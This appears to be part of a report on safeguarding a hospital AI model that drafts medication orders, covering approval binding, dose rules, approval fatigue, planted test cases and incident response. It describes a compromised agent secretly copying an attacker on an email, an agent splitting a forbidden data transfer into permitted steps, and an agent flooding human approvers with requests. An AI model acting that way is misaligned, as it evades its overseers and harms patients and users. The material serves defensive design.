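*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for a useful approval. An attacker who controls the AI agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that then runs. European payment rules already impose something like the second condition by linking the code a customer enters to the amount and the payee. Four of the eight agent runtimes (programs that run agents) where the researchers could measure this failed the second condition, because the action could still change after a person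 had approved it.

The records system can meet the second condition by storing the draft, showing the doctor that stored copy, and including its hash in the doctor's signature. Before the pharmacy receives the order, the system calculates the hash again and rejects the order if the hashes differ. A component that changed 60 milligrams to 132 after the doctor signed would invalidate the signature.

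### Limits in ordinary code

The connector's dose rules are ordinary code, so no prompt can override them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sensible order for such checks. Rules that always block an action come first, then rules that automatically allow low-risk actions, and a person decides the rest. The connector would block any dose above the maximum, allow the assistant to read the chart the doctor has open, and leave the decision on draft orders to the doctor.

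Checking each action separately can miss harm that builds up over several. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoices into a file, and several steps later asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the last request looks harmless. Similarly, two orders for 60 milligrams of enoxaparin, filed an hour apart, would each pass the dose rule but together double the patient's dose. The connector should therefore add up all of a patient's active orders for a drug. It should also limit how many drafts it accepts per doctor per hour, and stop filing orders after rejecting several in a row. If the rule-checking code crashes, the connector should file nothing, because doctors can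 still enter orders by hand.

The 15-minute tokens proposed for the connector limit what a thief can do with them. They also let the hospital cut off the assistant's access to every chart within 15 minutes by having the records system stop issuing tokens. Network restrictions make it harder to send stolen data out, but they can't stop a wrong dose because it travels over the same approved connection as a correct one.

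### Showing the doctor the original data

Approval is a useful safeguard only if the screen accurately shows what the agent is about to do. Kodathala and colleagues compared two kinds of confirmation card, one containing the agent's own description of the action and one generated by trusted code from the action itself. In one test, a compromised agent tried to email a report to the user's boss and secretly copy an attacker. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All of them approved the email when they saw the agent's description and refused it when the card listed both recipients. Across all the tests with these models, the trusted card raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. No people took part, so the results don't show how often a doctor would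 notice the same details.

The hospital's records system should build the signing screen from its own data. It can read the weight directly from the chart, with its unit and date, and calculate the dose per kilogram. For the faulty order, the doctor would see a dose of 132 milligrams, a weight of 60 kilograms, and 2.2 milligrams per kilogram beside the usual 1.0. The assistant's explanation can appear underneath, labeled as unchecked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that approval prompts also show whether the user could undo the action. These measures don't help if a nurse entered the wrong weight in the chart.

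### How well human approval works

People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

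Anthropic was arguing for its automated reviewer. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so real users might be more careful. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, which suggests that people pay more attention to a substantial question than to a stream of small ones.

Better information helps people reject unsafe requests, though it takes time to read. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. They approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when they saw a short description, 32.5% when they saw the user's original instruction and a full log, and 24.2% when they saw a display that linked the relevant steps. The difference between the full log and the linked display could be due to chance. The median decision took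 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the linked display.

Letting users write their own permission rules can weaken protection. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds. Participants who were asked about every action let through about 40% of the actions that went beyond their request, while those who set rules in advance let through about 60%, because they mostly chose "ask me" as the rule and then said yes. The hospital should have its pharmacists set the limits instead of leaving them to each doctor.

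Doctors also defer to wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three cases, and their scores were 14.0 percentage points lower than the other half's after adjustment. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong, and inexperienced radiologists' fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

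Adding warnings to the ordering screen may achieve little. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. Many such alerts are clinically inappropriate, so overriding them is often correct, but the habit makes it easier to miss an important one.

The hospital should therefore keep the doctor's signature but not count on it to catch most errors. The assistant should not ask permission to read a chart that the doctor has already opened. For the most dangerous drugs, a pharmacist can calculate the dose from the chart before seeing the assistant's figure, so that they aren't tempted to agree with it. The limit on drafts also matters, because in Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, an agent that flooded a modeled human approver with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, even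 against their best design.

### How many orders a failure could reach

The number of orders a fault affects is

orders per hour × hours until someone stops the assistant × share of orders affected.

Suppose 32 hospitals of this size share one installation of the assistant. If each drafts 300 orders a day, together they draft 400 an hour. The table uses times from three real incidents.

| Hours | Incident | Every order affected | 10% affected | 1% affected |
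|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | LiteLLM's malicious releases in March 2026 (2 hours 32 minutes, rounded up) | 1,200 | 120 | 12 |
| 11 | Altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace | 4,400 | 440 | 44 |
| 16 | Retired instructions restored to Grok | 6,400 | 640 | 64 |

These times are not unusual for public software. PyPI took 3 hours 42 minutes to quarantine malicious releases of another package, telnyx. A malicious version of elementary-data, a Python data tool, was available for a little over 11 hours in April 2026, according to heise online's *Script Injection and Data Theft*. The security company StepSecurity says an outside user reported it.

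But a hospital could easily take longer to notice a problem. Grok's replies were public and obviously offensive, and LiteLLM's malware crashed a computer. Nobody would notice a dose 10% too high as quickly. The intruders at Mittwald went undetected for eight days. At 400 orders an hour, a hospital would process 76,800 orders in that time.

A fault can also continue after the operator notices it. xAI said it noticed Grok's bad replies on the morning of July 8 (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). Engadget reported that the update stayed live until about 3 p.m., so at least three of its 16 hours came after xAI had noticed. In the hospitals, a three-hour delay would expose another 1,200 orders.

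### Monitoring the live assistant

Planted test cases can help detect a failed or compromised component sooner. At random times, monitoring software sends orders for fictitious patients through the same screens that doctors use and compares each resulting draft with an answer that pharmacists wrote in advance. The records system blocks these drafts before they reach the pharmacy.

Let *k* be the number of planted cases per hour and *s* the share of orders that the fault affects. The average wait until a planted case goes wrong is 1/(*ks*) hours, and in that time the fault affects

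400*s* × 1/(*ks*) = 400/*k* real orders.

The share *s* cancels out because a rare fault takes longer to find but reaches patients more slowly. With four planted cases an hour, the fault affects an average of 100 orders before it is detected, and there is a 95% chance of detecting it before it affects 300. With 20 planted cases an hour, these figures fall to 20 and 60. The calculation assumes that the faulty component can't recognize the planted cases and that they include the drugs it affects. The fictitious patients therefore need believable histories, and the vendor should not know which patients are fictitious.

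Planted credentials, like those in Liu and colleagues' gateway study, can detect theft, which test cases don't. No legitimate program uses them, so any attempt to use one is a reason to investigate. A planted Amazon key might have exposed LiteLLM's October attacker, who tried out stolen Amazon credentials the same day. Staff should put a different credential in each component so that an alarm shows which component leaked. Planted credentials won't detect a thief who only copies patient charts.

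The third method checks the gateway. A small program takes a random sample of the prompts that the orchestrator has logged, sends them directly to the model provider, and compares the proposed orders with those that came through the gateway. It never runs the tool calls. Staff must first measure how often two direct answers to the same prompt disagree. If that happens 1% of the time, 200 comparisons a day should produce about two disagreements. Seven or more would occur by chance on fewer than one day in 200. A gateway that altered 5% of orders would produce seven or more on about 95% of days. The comparison can't detect a faulty wrapper or connector, because both copies of the prompt would contain the same error.

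### What to do when an alarm sounds

1. Stop consequential actions. The hospital hosts the connector, so its staff can switch off order filing without the vendor's help. Someone on every shift needs the authority to do this without asking a manager. Staff should also warn the wards and check recent orders whose next dose is due, starting with the most dangerous drugs.
2. Switch to the fallback. Doctors enter orders directly in the records system. A backup model behind the same gateway or orchestrator is not a fallback, because whatever altered the first model's orders could alter the second's.
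3. Preserve the logs. Staff copy the logs, the settings, the running program and any suspicious files before anyone restarts or reinstalls anything. They should ask the vendor and the gateway company to do the same at once, since cloud systems may delete old logs automatically.
4. Replace credentials. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to treat every credential on an affected system as compromised. Staff should revoke the old ones first, issue new ones from a clean computer, and keep them away from the suspect component. If there are signs of theft, this can't wait until every log has been copied.
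5. Identify affected decisions. The search should start from the moment the faulty version went live, not from the first complaint. If a pharmacist needs three minutes per order, rechecking 6,400 orders takes 320 hours, or 40 pharmacists for an eight-hour shift. Good logs may show that only some of the orders passed through the faulty component.
6. Tell the people affected. Patients need to know what happened to their own treatment, what staff have checked and what is still uncertain. The hospital and the vendor also make any reports the law requires.
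7. Restore from a verified version. LiteLLM compared its earlier releases with their source code and published hashes of the clean ones. Users could return to one of those immediately, but the next new release came six days after the attack. The hospital should repeat its end-to-end test and reopen the assistant on one ward first.

### Decisions that outlast the software

Installing a clean version changes only future orders. A wrong order for 132 milligrams every twelve hours stays active in the records system, and nurses will keep giving that dose until someone cancels the order. A patient could receive two doses in 16 hours. Other staff may have copied the order into a discharge prescription or a letter to the family doctor, and a doctor who saw unexplained bleeding may have changed a different drug. The assistant could also read the wrong order from the chart and treat it as the patient's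 established dose.

Staff therefore have to trace each wrong order to the doses given and the later decisions that relied on it. They also need to look for orders that should have been placed but weren't. If the assistant wrongly told a doctor that a patient didn't need a blood thinner, a search of filed orders would not find that patient. The hospital needs a record of the questions put to the assistant and its answers, as well as the orders.

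### The cost of stopping

Shutting down a system can also harm patients. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collected 316 reports of harm from 59 published studies and Reddit posts. Patients with strokes, cardiac arrests or major injuries were at particular risk, because delays of minutes to hours can decide whether they recover. A 2024 attack in the United Kingdom reportedly led to 170 incidents of harm from canceled transfusions and operations, and one confirmed death. The collection can't show how common such harm is, because it includes only cases that somebody described.

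Outages can happen without an attack. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals after a faulty update to a security product in July 2024. Most of the hospital services they tracked recovered within six hours, but 7.8% took more than 48 hours. They note that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without their systems, and that doing so is associated with more medical errors.

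The decision to stop depends on whether the fault or the fallback poses the greater risk. Let *s* again be the share of orders affected, *c* the chance that an affected order harms a patient despite the other checks, and *f* the extra chance of harm per order under the fallback. Stopping is safer when *s* × *c* > *f*. If the fallback harms one extra patient per 2,000 orders, and one in ten affected orders causes harm, the hospital should stop once the fault affects more than 0.5% of orders.

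In the first hour nobody will know *s*, and an attacker could increase it. The default should be to stop using the assistant to draft orders, because entering them by hand adds little work. If each order takes two extra minutes, each hospital needs about ten more hours of doctors' time a day. Shutting down the records system would be more disruptive because staff would also lose charts and test results, so the hospital must be able to disconnect the assistant while keeping the records system running.

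Emergency staff need a fallback that works within minutes, such as printed dosing tables by weight and kidney function. Every month, one ward should work a full shift without the assistant, sometimes at night, and record the delays and errors. The drills keep doctors in practice and give the hospital its own estimate of *f*.
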